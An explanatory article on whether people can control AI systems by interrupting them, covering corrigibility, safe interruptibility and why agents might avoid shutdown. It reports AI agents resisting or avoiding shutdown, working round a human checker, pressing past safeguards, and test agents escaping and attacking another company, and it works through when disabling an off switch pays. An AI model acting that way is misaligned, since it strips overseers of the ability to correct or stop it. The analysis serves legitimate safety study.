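# Can humans control AI systems by being able to interrupt them?

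## What do control and interruptibility mean?

Human control over an artificial intelligence (AI) system is people's ability to decide what the system does, and to change or end its behaviour when it departs from that. An interruption is any outside act that pauses, redirects or ends what the system is doing. A system is interruptible if the people with authority over it can interrupt it effectively whenever they choose. Interrupting an AI system can raise more theoretical questions than using the emergency stop on a factory machine, which cannot learn that the stop exists. Some AI systems learn from what happens to them, and some can predict what the person at the button is about to do. Much of the technical literature on interrupting such systems dates from 2015 or later. Interruption has become a more pressing practical issue since then, because companies now let AI systems move money,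 change software and write to customers without anyone checking each step.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses a software agent to pay its suppliers. In AI, an agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to pursue a goal. This one runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to produce new text. The model can only produce text, so ordinary software around it turns certain lines of its output into actions, such as opening an email, looking up a purchase order or sending a payment instruction to the bank. The software feeds the result back to the model as more text, and the model writes the next line. This repeats until no invoices remain. The mailbox, order database and bank connection are the agent's tools.

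Everything goes well for a few weeks. Then one supplier changes its billing software and starts sending automatic reminders, and the agent pays those too. Nobody has attacked the agent, and no part of it has failed. It was told to leave no invoice unpaid, and the reminders look just like invoices.

An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its next action from what it has observed. *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a proposal for keeping robots from learning to block their own stop buttons, describes a policy as a mapping from states to actions. The invoice agent's policy is whatever the model, its instructions and the surrounding software together produce when a given document arrives. Many agents acquire their policy by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. After an action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and training shifts the policy towards actions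 that bring more reward.

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and an idealised agent takes whichever action has the highest expected value, meaning the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose settling a debt once and on time is worth 10, settling it a day late is worth 6, and paying it twice is worth 0. The agent receives a document that is 80 per cent likely to be a real invoice and otherwise duplicates one already paid on time. Paying at once is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Asking a clerk first, which takes a day, is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8, so the agent pays. If the document is only 60 per cent likely to be real, paying is worth 6 and asking is worth 7.6, so the agent asks. Nobody writes such a table into an agent that runs on a language model, but theorists use utility functions because they allow proofs about what an agent with given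 goals would do. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) analysed shutdown this way in *Corrigibility*.

### Control as a loop

People who write at length about losing control of AI seldom say what control is, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, pointed out. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, with the proviso that the outcome must not be a foregone conclusion. (The sun rises every day, and nobody is in control of it.)

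In their account, control works through a loop, an idea they take from control engineering and from cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation in machines, organisms and organisations. One of their examples is an office to be kept within two degrees of 20°C. A thermometer measures the temperature, a decision rule compares the reading with the target and selects a response, and a heater or cooler carries it out. The thermometer then takes a new reading, which includes the effect of the heating or cooling. The decision rule also needs a reasonably accurate model of the room, or it will select responses that make things worse.

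The company's goal is to pay every debt once and on time. The bank statement is the observation, a clerk makes the comparison by checking payments against purchase orders, and the means of acting is the clerk's power to cut the agent off from the bank. To interrupt the agent, someone has to go through this loop once. They notice the duplicate payments, decide that they warrant a stop, reach the system, halt it and then repair what it did. Control requires both seeing the duplicates and having the password to the payment system, so a clerk who sees them but lacks the password has no control, nor does a manager who has the password but never looks at the statement.

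A complete loop can still be too weak or too slow. Chin and colleagues draw on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a regulator needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances it faces. A heater that copes with mild weather is too weak for a blizzard, and a thermostat that takes one reading a year is too slow for any weather. A monthly check of the accounts is also too slow when the agent sends a payment every few minutes. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice, as with a powerful heater configured never to run at full power. Similarly, a finance department might have a working stop command but a standing order never to use it in the last week of the quarter.

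Their concept of control is broader than most. It covers people's control over the things people want, and they hold that humanity might keep this without directly controlling AI systems. In the example, the company wants to pay its suppliers, and a perfectly executed stop leaves the suppliers unpaid. Interruption bears directly only on control over the agent, which is a narrower matter.

### Control and oversight

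Laws and standards for AI often ask for "human oversight", a phrase writers use interchangeably with "control". *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reviews how management scholars and AI researchers use the two words and proposes a distinction. Control is operational, and people exercise it before or while the system runs in order to prevent failures. The paper quotes an older definition of control from the study of corporations, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Oversight either takes place after the event or belongs to policy and governance, and it detects failures, remedies them, or gives people an incentive to avoid future ones. The paper uses "supervision" to cover both.

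Under this division, control includes a spending limit in the bank connection, a clerk who watches the payment queue and can block an item, and shutdown procedures. Oversight includes the annual audit and an automatic alert for unusual payments. The alert prevents nothing unless somebody who receives it can act on the agent, which is why Manheim and Homewood say that preventative oversight depends on control.

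Whether a person is overseeing a system or is one of its controls depends on what counts as part of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector oversees the system if it consists of the production line alone, but is one of its controls if the system includes both. Manheim and Homewood accept either description and ask only that managers state which one they use. The distinction is therefore better for classifying actions by their timing than for classifying people or job titles. Timing determines whether a person can act soon enough, for example before money leaves an account.

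### Five things to do about a wrong payment

The clerk has now spotted the duplicates and has several options, which differ in what they leave behind.

The mildest interruption is a pause, in which the agent stops, keeps its place, and continues when a person allows it. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the everyday example of a driver who halts an automatic parking manoeuvre while a group of preschoolers walks past, then lets the car finish.

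The clerk could also redirect the agent while it works. She might reject a single payment, correct an amount, hold everything from the one supplier, or pay that supplier by hand for a while. Herrmann orders such acts by the mental effort they take, from rejecting a decision, to modifying it, to changing the data or thresholds behind it for the case at hand. He uses "intervention" only for temporary and exceptional changes after which the system resumes its normal course, which excludes emergency stops and lasting reconfiguration. Interruption is a broader term because it includes the emergency stop. Herrmann adds that users must be able to tell whether the system has resumed. If the clerk puts a hold on the supplier and forgets it, the duplicate payments stop, but the company also misses payments it owes.

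Shutdown ends the agent's operation. It stops both correct and incorrect payments, but it does not cancel instructions that the bank has already accepted. A safe state is one in which the halted system does no further harm through its actions or its absence. Whether shutdown leaves the company in a safe state depends on what other payments are due that day and whether anyone still knows how to make them.

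None of this brings back the money. Reversing the effects is separate work that mostly happens outside the agent, such as when the bank recalls a transfer or the supplier issues a refund. Banks can sometimes catch a fraud in time to reverse the transaction, but nobody can undo the leak of a document or restore a deleted archive that has no backup. Manheim and Homewood, who give the bank example, say the main limit on after-the-fact oversight is whether people can undo the action or sufficiently mitigate its consequences. They add that a review that repairs nothing can still be worthwhile because it can help prevent the next failure.

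Last, the company has to correct the goal. If the clerk restarts the agent with its old instructions, the agent will pay the next reminder that arrives. Somebody must rewrite "leave no invoice unpaid" as something closer to "pay each debt once", or retrain the model if rewriting fails. Soares and colleagues call shutdown "a brute form of correction" because it stops the behaviour without changing the goal behind it.

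### Two meanings of interruptibility

In guidance for companies that build and run AI agents, interruptibility has a broad meaning: people can safely pause, redirect and stop an agent at any point and reverse what it has done, and the agent cannot tamper with the means they use. This covers four of the clerk's five options but not the correction of goals. It also includes repair, which Manheim and Homewood would class as oversight, so the two sets of terms do not match exactly.

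Interruptibility in this sense is a property of the whole system of software, permissions and people. If a company's invoice agent has administrator rights over the account a clerk uses to switch it off, it could switch itself back on, whatever model it uses. The usual remedy is to put the off switch where the agent has no access, such as with the company's bank. The company also has to decide who is allowed to stop the agent. Letting any supplier halt it by email would make it easy to interrupt but would reduce the company's control over it.

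The narrow sense comes from research on agents that are still learning. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how to keep such an agent from learning to prevent or seek interruptions. This is a concern because an interruption usually reduces the agent's reward. Suppose the invoice agent is still in training and earns reward for each invoice it settles, and the clerk tends to step in when a payment exceeds €10,000. Over many trials, splitting large payments into small ones brings more reward, so training strengthens the habit, even if the agent has no concept of a clerk. Her stop command still works, but she notices fewer and fewer of the payments she would have questioned.

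Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during learning have no lasting effect on its behavior, so that in the long run it acts as though it will not be interrupted again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, asks: "How can we design agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions?"

Orseau and Armstrong distinguished this property from plain interruptibility. They call a policy interruptible if, on a signal, a substitute policy temporarily takes over the agent's behaviour and makes it, for example, stop moving or step back from a cliff. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) notes that designers can add such an override to any policy. Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 work examined the separate question of what the agent learns under the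 override.

Readers have confused the two senses from the start. Newspapers described the 2016 result as Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. El Mhamdi and colleagues called that misleading, since "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge" and the hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid the switch. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) blamed "uninformed media coverage" for the idea that the result solves the general problem of an AI that tries to prevent its own shutdown. The confusion also occurs in technical writing. *Enter the Matrix* credits the 2016 paper with showing that reinforcement learning can be "interruptible", but explains the word in the broad sense, as halted or steered by hand away from danger.

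El Mhamdi and colleagues are right about the purpose of the 2016 paper, but their remark about kill switches fits a robot on a power cable better than the invoice agent. Interruption in the broad sense is hard when payments have already reached the bank and access rights are spread over several services, and a safely interruptible learning algorithm doesn't solve those problems. Conversely, a company could build a stop that the agent cannot interfere with, while repeated interruptions still train the agent into habits that keep the clerk from using that stop.

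### Where corrigibility fits

Corrigibility is the disposition to accept, and help with, correction by the people responsible for a system. Soares and colleagues list four minimum requirements. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive the people making those attempts. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It preserves people's ability to correct both it and any new agents it creates. Soares and colleagues also wrote formal criteria for the special case of a shutdown button. If the clerk's stop command no longer reached the bank connection, a corrigible invoice agent that noticed the fault would tell her. If it passed half the invoices to a second agent, it would make sure she could stop that one too.

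Safe interruptibility is a small part of controlling an AI system. Yudkowsky describes it as a subproblem of corrigibility for systems that repeat what worked last time and drop what did not. It changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it does not affect an agent that acts to prevent a shutdown it foresees but has never experienced.

Interruptibility in the broad sense overlaps with corrigibility, but neither implies the other. A simple payment script stops when somebody ends the process, though it has no disposition to accept correction. Soares and colleagues say that the problem of corrigibility arises only when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling its shutdown code or talking people out of using it. Even a perfectly corrigible agent will keep paying reminders for months if nobody reads the bank statement and sees a reason to stop it.

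There is also disagreement about whether safety should come from limits on what the agent can do or from what it has an incentive to do. The broad definition requires that the agent be unable to tamper with the stop. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its makers but cannot, because a sufficiently capable one might find a way around limits that had seemed solid. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counter the heating coil. They wanted a design in which the incentive to resist never arises. For the clerk, though, a barrier of this kind has the advantage that she can test it in advance by cutting the agent's bank access and checking whether the payments stop. A disposition is harder to test, because an agent may accept a trial shutdown for reasons that would not hold when she needs it to stop.

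## Does control rest on being able to interrupt?

The strongest form of the claim is that people control an AI system exactly to the extent that they can interrupt it. Being able to interrupt a system would then be necessary for control, so instructions, training and rules would give people no control over a system that nobody can stop. It would also be sufficient, so people who can halt a system whenever they like would have all the control they need, because they could correct any mistake and start again.

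The best argument for the claim is that people make mistakes when they set up an agent, because they have to guess what situations it will meet. Unless someone can halt the agent, the first set of instructions has to be right. The company that told its invoice agent to leave no invoice unpaid, for example, had not thought of automatic reminders. If the clerk can halt the agent, the company makes only a few duplicate payments and can try again with better instructions.

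### Turing's power switch and Wiener's warning

The idea of controlling a thinking machine through its power supply is nearly as old as the electronic computer. *Can digital computers think?* (Turing, 1951) was a BBC radio talk mostly about whether a suitably programmed computer could count as a brain. Near the end, Turing imagined machines more intelligent than people. He remarked that even if we could keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He was making a point about human pride and did not argue that cutting the power would work.

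A more relevant passage comes earlier in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, where Turing discusses Ada Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer, could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. He agreed that this described the computers of his day. A mathematician planned the whole calculation in advance and wanted as little doubt as possible about what would happen. But Turing said people can also give a machine orders without knowing what will result, just as they can plant a seed without understanding germination. Foresight gave the mathematician control with hardly any need to interrupt the machine, and someone who runs a program with unforeseeable results gives up that kind of control.

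Nine years later, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician whose book gave cybernetics its name, rejected the popular assumption that people can always interfere with a machine because they built it. His main reason, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), was that machines already worked faster than people, so a person might understand what a machine was doing only long after it had finished. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes are good. Learning added to the difficulty, because checkers programs that learned from past games could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training, using tactics the programmers had not foreseen.

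Wiener also pointed out that the power to stop a machine is useless if the operator doesn't know it needs stopping. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand because he receives no signals about the position of his limbs. In another of his examples, a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises output. Unsaleable stock bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

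Wiener warned that if we use a machine whose operation we "cannot efficiently interfere" with once it has started, we need to be very certain that the goal we gave it is the one we really want. On this view, a machine that nobody can interrupt may still do no harm if its purpose is right. Wiener treated interruption and a correct purpose as separate protections, so the claim that control rests on interruption goes further than his.

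It also goes further than Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper on safe interruptibility. They wrote only that the property "can be useful to take control of a robot that is misbehaving", in a passage quoted in the World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016).

### Control without a stop

If interruptibility is necessary for control, nothing else should be able to replace it. The obvious substitutes are limited permissions, prior approval and sound goals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Interruptibility is one of them. Two others are "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, and human oversight, which includes approval before sensitive actions.

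A daily limit on what an agent can spend only gives people more time to stop it, but a limit on the total can replace the ability to stop it. Suppose the bank lets the invoice agent pay out at most €2,000 a day. The company can lose up to €14,000 if the clerk takes a week to notice a problem and stop the agent, and up to €60,000 if she takes thirty days. If she can never stop it, the possible loss keeps growing. But if the agent pays from a separate account that holds €20,000 and that nobody refills, the company can lose at most €20,000, whether or not anyone can stop the agent.

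For a narrow task with a tolerable worst case, people can have control without being able to interrupt. An interruption, as defined earlier, is an outside act on what a system is doing. The size of the account was fixed before the agent started, so an empty account is not an interruption. A defender of the claim that control rests on interruption might call it a stop arranged in advance, but if every boundary counts as an interruption, the claim is true only by definition.

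This concession covers fewer systems as agents take on more work. Whoever sets a limit has to foresee what could go wrong and still leave the agent enough room to do useful work. The invoice agent's duplicate payments, for example, were all within its limits. When a limit turns out to be wrong, somebody has to interrupt the agent by changing the limit during the run.

The mechanisms that limit an AI system can often also stop it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, points out that a model's output takes effect only through the program around it. People can therefore halt the system, whatever the model produces, by revoking a password or digital key, closing an account or cutting a connection. The same key also determines what the system is allowed to do.

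Perez uses trains to show how limits and stops work together. No regulation can change the physics of how long a train takes to brake, but a speed limit can ensure that the available braking is good enough. Where nobody can guarantee a stop from inside an AI agent, he wants advance limits on what the agent can do and external controls that work without its cooperation.

Requiring prior approval protects against human inattention in a way that the power to interrupt does not. If a clerk must approve each payment an AI system makes, no payments go out while she is at lunch, whereas if she can only stop payments, they continue without her. The drawback of requiring approval is that it delays payments.

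Bengio and colleagues write that nobody can approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. They also report that two AI companies, Anthropic and Perplexity, regard approval fatigue as a core weakness, because people who see many confirmation requests begin to accept them without looking. Anthropic measured how people use its agents and found that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users do, but also interrupt more often. This is some evidence that control rests on being able to interrupt, since people who know these tools well seem to move from approving to interrupting.

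Wiener's warning leaves sound goals as the alternative to interruption. If the invoice agent's goals matched the company's, it would pay each debt once and nobody would need to stop it. That would be a good outcome, but not control in the sense used here, which includes the ability to change what a system does. If the company decided to leave one supplier unpaid during a dispute, an agent with excellent goals and no stop might accept the decision, or it might judge that debts should be paid. Either way, the company would be relying on the agent's judgement of what is right.

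Li, Feng and Sun (2026) make a similar point about alignment in *Position*. They define alignment as training a model to follow human preferences and safety policies, which shapes what the system does by default. They use "controllability" for whether the system still yields to people with authority when its default behaviour is unsafe, contested or not good enough. They think a system needs both, and call controllability the "last line of defense". Their argument shows that people who have no other protection must be right about the alignment before they switch the system on, though it doesn't show that an aligned system would misbehave.

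Being able to interrupt an AI system is therefore necessary for controlling some systems but not others. Total limits are enough when people can list the possible harms in advance and tolerate the worst of them. When they can't, as with an agent that has broad access and an open-ended task, the limits, approval rules and goals will all sometimes be wrong, and people need to be able to interrupt the agent to correct them.

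### Steering and undoing

The claim that being able to interrupt a system is enough to control it is weaker than the claim that control requires it. Someone in a car with a brake but no steering wheel can avoid some collisions but can't steer to a destination. Likewise, a clerk who can only stop the invoice agent must either let it pay suppliers its own way or have no payments made at all.

The clerk can partly steer the agent by stopping it, rewriting its instructions, restarting it and watching what happens. The argument from human error relies on this cycle. It works for invoices because each failed attempt does little harm and the clerk can tell what went wrong. It works badly if one failure is ruinous, or if nobody knows which instruction to change.

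The claim that control rests on interruptibility is easier to defend, but much less informative, if interruptibility is used in the broad sense that covers redirecting an agent and reversing its actions. Bengio and colleagues advise developers to let people redirect an agent without ending the whole task, and to offer a range of responses from slowing it down, through pausing and isolating it, to full termination. Interruptibility in this sense includes steering an agent as well as stopping it, which is already most of what people mean by control.

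Herrmann distinguishes intervening in a running system from shutting it down in an emergency, and expects intervention to bring further benefits. People who intervene keep developing their own abilities, and their interventions can show how to reconfigure the AI. For example, a clerk who corrects an AI agent's individual payments learns which suppliers cause trouble. If she can only switch the agent off, both she and whoever has to improve it learn less.

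Stopping a system also doesn't undo what it has already done. Wiener's factory owner could halt the production line in a moment and still have the bottles it had already made. In a risk framework that Bengio and colleagues review, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI say that stopping an agent is insufficient without a way to reverse its effects. Google Cloud proposes an "undo stack", which groups an agent's actions so that people can reverse each group as a unit. This suits changes to a database, where the old values can be kept, but it can't reverse the effects of an email that somebody has already read.

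A formal result also seems to support the claim that being able to interrupt an AI system is enough to control it, but the proof assumes an agent that already behaves well towards its overseer. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a property called shutdown instructability and proves that it implies appropriate shutdown, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to users. The property is a variant of corrigibility, which in the paper requires an agent to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Adding an off switch to an agent that lacks this property does not provide the same guarantee.

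### When a stop gives control

A stop does give control in the right circumstances. For the clerk to get from the first duplicate payment to a good outcome, all of the following have to be true:

1. Somebody notices that the system is doing something wrong.
2. Somebody decides to stop it while there is still time.
3. The person who decides has the authority to stop it, and people without that authority cannot.
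4. The stop reaches every running part, including copies and any work the system has passed to other systems.
5. The system does not prevent or evade the stop.
6. Halting does less harm than continuing.
7. Whatever matters most is still undamaged, or people can still restore it.

If someone has set it up properly, an automatic monitor can detect a problem and decide whether to interrupt the system in place of a person. Perez observes that the safest arrangement is sometimes a machine that stops itself first and then calls a person. Stopping in time is a matter of degree, since a late stop can still limit the damage.

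People can fail to interrupt a system even when they are able and allowed to. Perez describes an accident at a Massachusetts transit station in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. The danger was visible, and anyone was allowed to press the marked stop button beside the escalator. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. An AI agent's errors are usually much harder to see, and the people who see them often have no way to stop the agent.

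Perez asks four questions about stopping an AI system: what people can halt, who may halt it, what evidence justifies halting it, and whose knowledge counts. The last is easy to overlook. A junior clerk may notice in the first week that an AI agent is making duplicate payments, but that won't help if her manager listens only to the company that sold the agent.

Authority can also be too easy to claim. In a case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger told it to. The stranger had only changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent's owner had less control over it because it was so easy to stop.

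Stopping an AI system at one point may leave it running elsewhere. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems, but it could not shut down the agents because it did not know where the intrusion came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents only four days later.

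Whether a system would resist interruption depends on its goals, its training, and whether it can interfere with the stop mechanism. A train resists only through its momentum, as Perez puts it, but a sufficiently capable agent could figure out how the mechanism works and act against it.

Halting can also be the more dangerous choice. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the process down in a set order. On a railway, stopping one train affects others across the network. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) extends this point to whole societies, arguing that control can become difficult even if advanced AI never becomes impossible to shut down. As AI spreads through infrastructure and institutions, people need independent alternatives to fall back on, and they need to know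 which consequences a shutdown can still prevent. A company that has dismissed everyone who knew how to pay suppliers by hand can still switch off its AI, but it would then struggle to pay them.

Since every condition has to hold, a stop can be much less reliable than any of its parts. Suppose each of the seven conditions holds 95 per cent of the time, independently. All seven then hold only about 70 per cent of the time (0.95⁷). Making one of them certain, for example with a switch that always reaches every part, raises the figure only to about 74 per cent, which shows why better switches alone may add little control. These numbers are invented, and real failures are not independent. Perez notes, for example, that an agent might corrupt the evidence people would use to decide whether to stop it, in which case its resistance would also prevent anyone from noticing.

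### One property among five

Li and colleagues list interruptibility as one of five properties a controllable AI system should have, without ranking it above the others. Of the other four, authority means that commands from people with a higher claim override the user's task and the agent's own plan. Runtime enforceability means that operators can impose limits while the system runs, for instance by blocking a forbidden action. Persistence means that a restriction stays in force over a long task and cannot be forgotten or bypassed. Auditability means that people can use records to inspect what happened. If they are right, interruption is one component of control rather than its basis.

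One could reply that the other four properties matter little if nobody can stop the system. An order of command is of little use if the person at the top cannot stop it. A persistent restriction has no effect if it never ends or changes an action, and a perfect log of an unstoppable system only records the damage, though it might help people build the next one. Enforceability is already partly a matter of interruption, since Li and colleagues define it to include redirecting unsafe plans and terminating execution.

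That reply is right about authority and persistence but overstates its point about enforceability. A bank connection that rejects every payment above €5,000 gives the company some control even if nobody can halt the agent.

Interruptibility also depends on the other four properties. Li and colleagues say that it takes more than a refusal from the model. The system has to abandon the unsafe course of action and must not continue it through other reasoning, other tools or another agent. A stop that meets this standard must be enforceable, or the system could ignore it, and it must persist, or the agent will resume by another route. It also needs authority behind it, or a stranger with the right display name could use it. Without records, people may not be able to tell whether it worked. Interruptibility is therefore central to the account, but control cannot rest on it alone.

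Experiments by Li and colleagues show how a stop fails when it is only a request. They wrote 900 high-risk tasks for agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. Each task included an explicit safety or control condition and behaviour the agent was not supposed to complete. The agents went on with this behaviour in 63 per cent of cases. Adding either of two publicly available sets of safeguards lowered the rate only to 58 or 59 per cent. For tasks that involved gathering information about internal systems, the rate was at least 90 per cent with or without the added safeguards.

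The agents often acknowledged a restriction, added some cautious language and then kept working towards the forbidden result. These rates do not describe everyday use, because Li and colleagues generated the tasks by drawing on techniques for defeating safeguards. They also did not test the separate control layer they propose, which would sit between the agent and its tools and could block an action or end the run. The results are therefore evidence against relying on instructions and add-on safeguards to stop an agent, but they do not show how well a stop would work if it cut off the agent's access from outside.

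## Why might an AI system avoid being switched off?

An agent that plans ahead chooses actions by predicting their results, and for most goals it can predict that it will achieve less if someone switches it off. Several researchers have concluded that a capable agent would have a reason to keep running, almost regardless of what people asked it to do.

### Chess, coffee and convergent goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that self-improving systems would come to behave roughly like the rational agents of economics, and that they would try to prevent harm to themselves. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something specifically counteracts them. His standard example is a chess robot, which *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) uses to respond to a common reassurance from roboticists, "We can always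 unplug it!" If the robot's utility function counts only chess, a future in which it is unplugged has a very low value because it wins no games, so preventing that future becomes a subgoal. If the robot also predicts that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, since nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general principle in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses about agents' goals. An agent pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals as a means to them. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so an agent's intelligence does not guarantee that its goals are good. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would help to achieve a wide range of final goals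 in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The most obvious example is staying in operation. Others are acquiring resources and preventing changes to one's goals.

The best-known illustration comes from *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot has the objective of fetching coffee. If it is intelligent enough, it will understand that it cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off on the way, so the objective gives it a reason to disable the switch. "There is no need to build self-preservation in," Russell wrote, in a passage that *The Value Alignment Problem* (Bruiger, 2021) quotes in order to dispute. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell blamed what he called the standard model of AI for this behaviour. In that model, people specify a fixed objective and the machine optimises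 it. People can seldom specify an objective completely, and a capable machine would defend even a faulty one against interference.

The robot can have a reason to keep the switch from working until it has delivered the coffee, even if it has no fear of death and places no value on its own existence. *SurvAIval* (2026), a test of self-preservation in AI agents, defines self-preservation without requiring a survival instinct and attributes the incentive to the agent's objective. It also limits the term to cases where shutting down, replacing, restricting or retraining the agent would better serve the people in charge, so a robot that dodges a car on the way to the café doesn't count.

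An agent might also avoid being switched off because it treats a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which people want an agent to shut down, but the agent learns to value the steps towards shutdown as well as shutdown itself. It may then stay on indefinitely to keep collecting reward for the steps.

### When disabling the switch pays

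Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward at each step of a 100-step task. With probability *p*, someone will stop it after step 10. It can disable its off switch at the start, but this reduces its total reward by 1 unit.

If the agent leaves the switch alone, it earns 100 units with probability 1 − *p* and 10 units with probability *p*, so its expected total is 100(1 − *p*) + 10*p* = 100 − 90*p*. If it disables the switch, it earns 100 − 1 = 99 units for certain. Disabling the switch gives the higher expected total when 99 is greater than 100 − 90*p*, or when *p* is greater than 1/90 (about 1.1 per cent). A small chance of interruption is enough because the agent would lose 90 units if it were interrupted, but loses only one by disabling the switch.

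The threshold moves a great deal when the numbers change:

| Change to the example | Disabling pays when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| Disabling costs 45 units | 50% |
| The task lasts 12 steps | 50% |
| Each step counts 10% less than the one before | about 29% |
| Each step counts half as much as the one before | never |

The argument that an AI system would avoid being switched off depends mainly on four assumptions. The first is that the agent maximises, so it takes the option with the higher expected total even when the difference is tiny. The second is that it gives enough weight to later steps to have a reason to stay on. The third is that it knows the switch exists and what it does. The fourth is that it can reach the switch or someone who controls it, which fails if the company keeps the switch at its bank.

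The example also assumes that the remaining steps bring positive reward. If each step lost the agent a unit of reward instead of earning one, it would do better to get itself switched off. *AI Safety Gridworlds* similarly notes that an agent that receives no reward after shutdown is indifferent to the switch only if its expected future reward is exactly zero.

### The off-switch task of 2017

*AI Safety Gridworlds* turned this argument into a small experiment. An agent in a warehouse moves one square at a time towards a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. The direct route passes through a square where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends at step 100. A button off that route disables the interruption.

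*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task, gives the totals. The direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if no interruption occurs. The detour to the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. An interrupted agent loses a point at each of 100 steps, so with a 50 per cent chance of interruption the direct route averages 0.5 × 42 − 0.5 × 100 = −29 points. Pressing the button would still give a higher average score if the chance of interruption were only 3 per cent.

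In the 2017 experiment, researchers trained two learning algorithms on the task. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow was indifferent to the interruptions because of the way it learns from them. A2C used a small neural network that had never read about switches or planned to defeat one. It learned to press the button by trial and error, just as the invoice agent learned to split large payments, so the assumption that the system knows about the switch is weaker than it sounds.

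An agent can also leave a switch alone for reasons unrelated to accepting interruption. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the task to language models without telling them the rules. One model got a nearly perfect safety score, but it had walked into the interruption square because it mistook the square for an object to collect.

### Systems with no stake in their existence

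Many critics think the argument's proponents project human or animal motives onto machines. Bruiger, for example, holds that only self-maintaining systems, such as organisms, have goals of their own, and that survival is their final goal rather than a means to something else. In his view, machines that don't maintain themselves only carry out commands. A machine can't fetch coffee while switched off, but he argues that it doesn't follow that the machine will act to stay on. The "missing step" is a further goal of optimising, which means letting nothing obstruct its task. He also holds that a machine with no concept of its own existence will not protect itself unless people tell it to.

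A2C is a counterexample to the last claim. It had no concept of its existence, and nobody told it to protect itself, but it learned to disable the interruption. Bruiger is right that something has to supply the pressure to optimise. In A2C's case the training algorithm supplied it, and any training that rewards success would do so to some degree. People don't have to add this pressure as a separate instruction, and may add it without noticing. Bruiger's objection does hold for a program that carries out a fixed list of commands.

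### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use mathematics to answer the charge of anthropomorphism, which they associate with writers including Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador (2019). They use a Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for which state follows each action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.

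"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there on, averaged across many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent has a power of 1/2, because that is the average reward of the one state it can stay in. An agent that can still choose between two states to settle in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

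The result about shutdown comes from swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three places and stay there: shutdown, a left room or a right room. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these places in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so the optimal policy avoids it in the other four. With nine rooms and ten different rewards, shutdown is best in a tenth of the arrangements. Turner and colleagues prove a general version, in which at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function favour ending up somewhere other than a given place where the agent could stay. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, whereas staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open.

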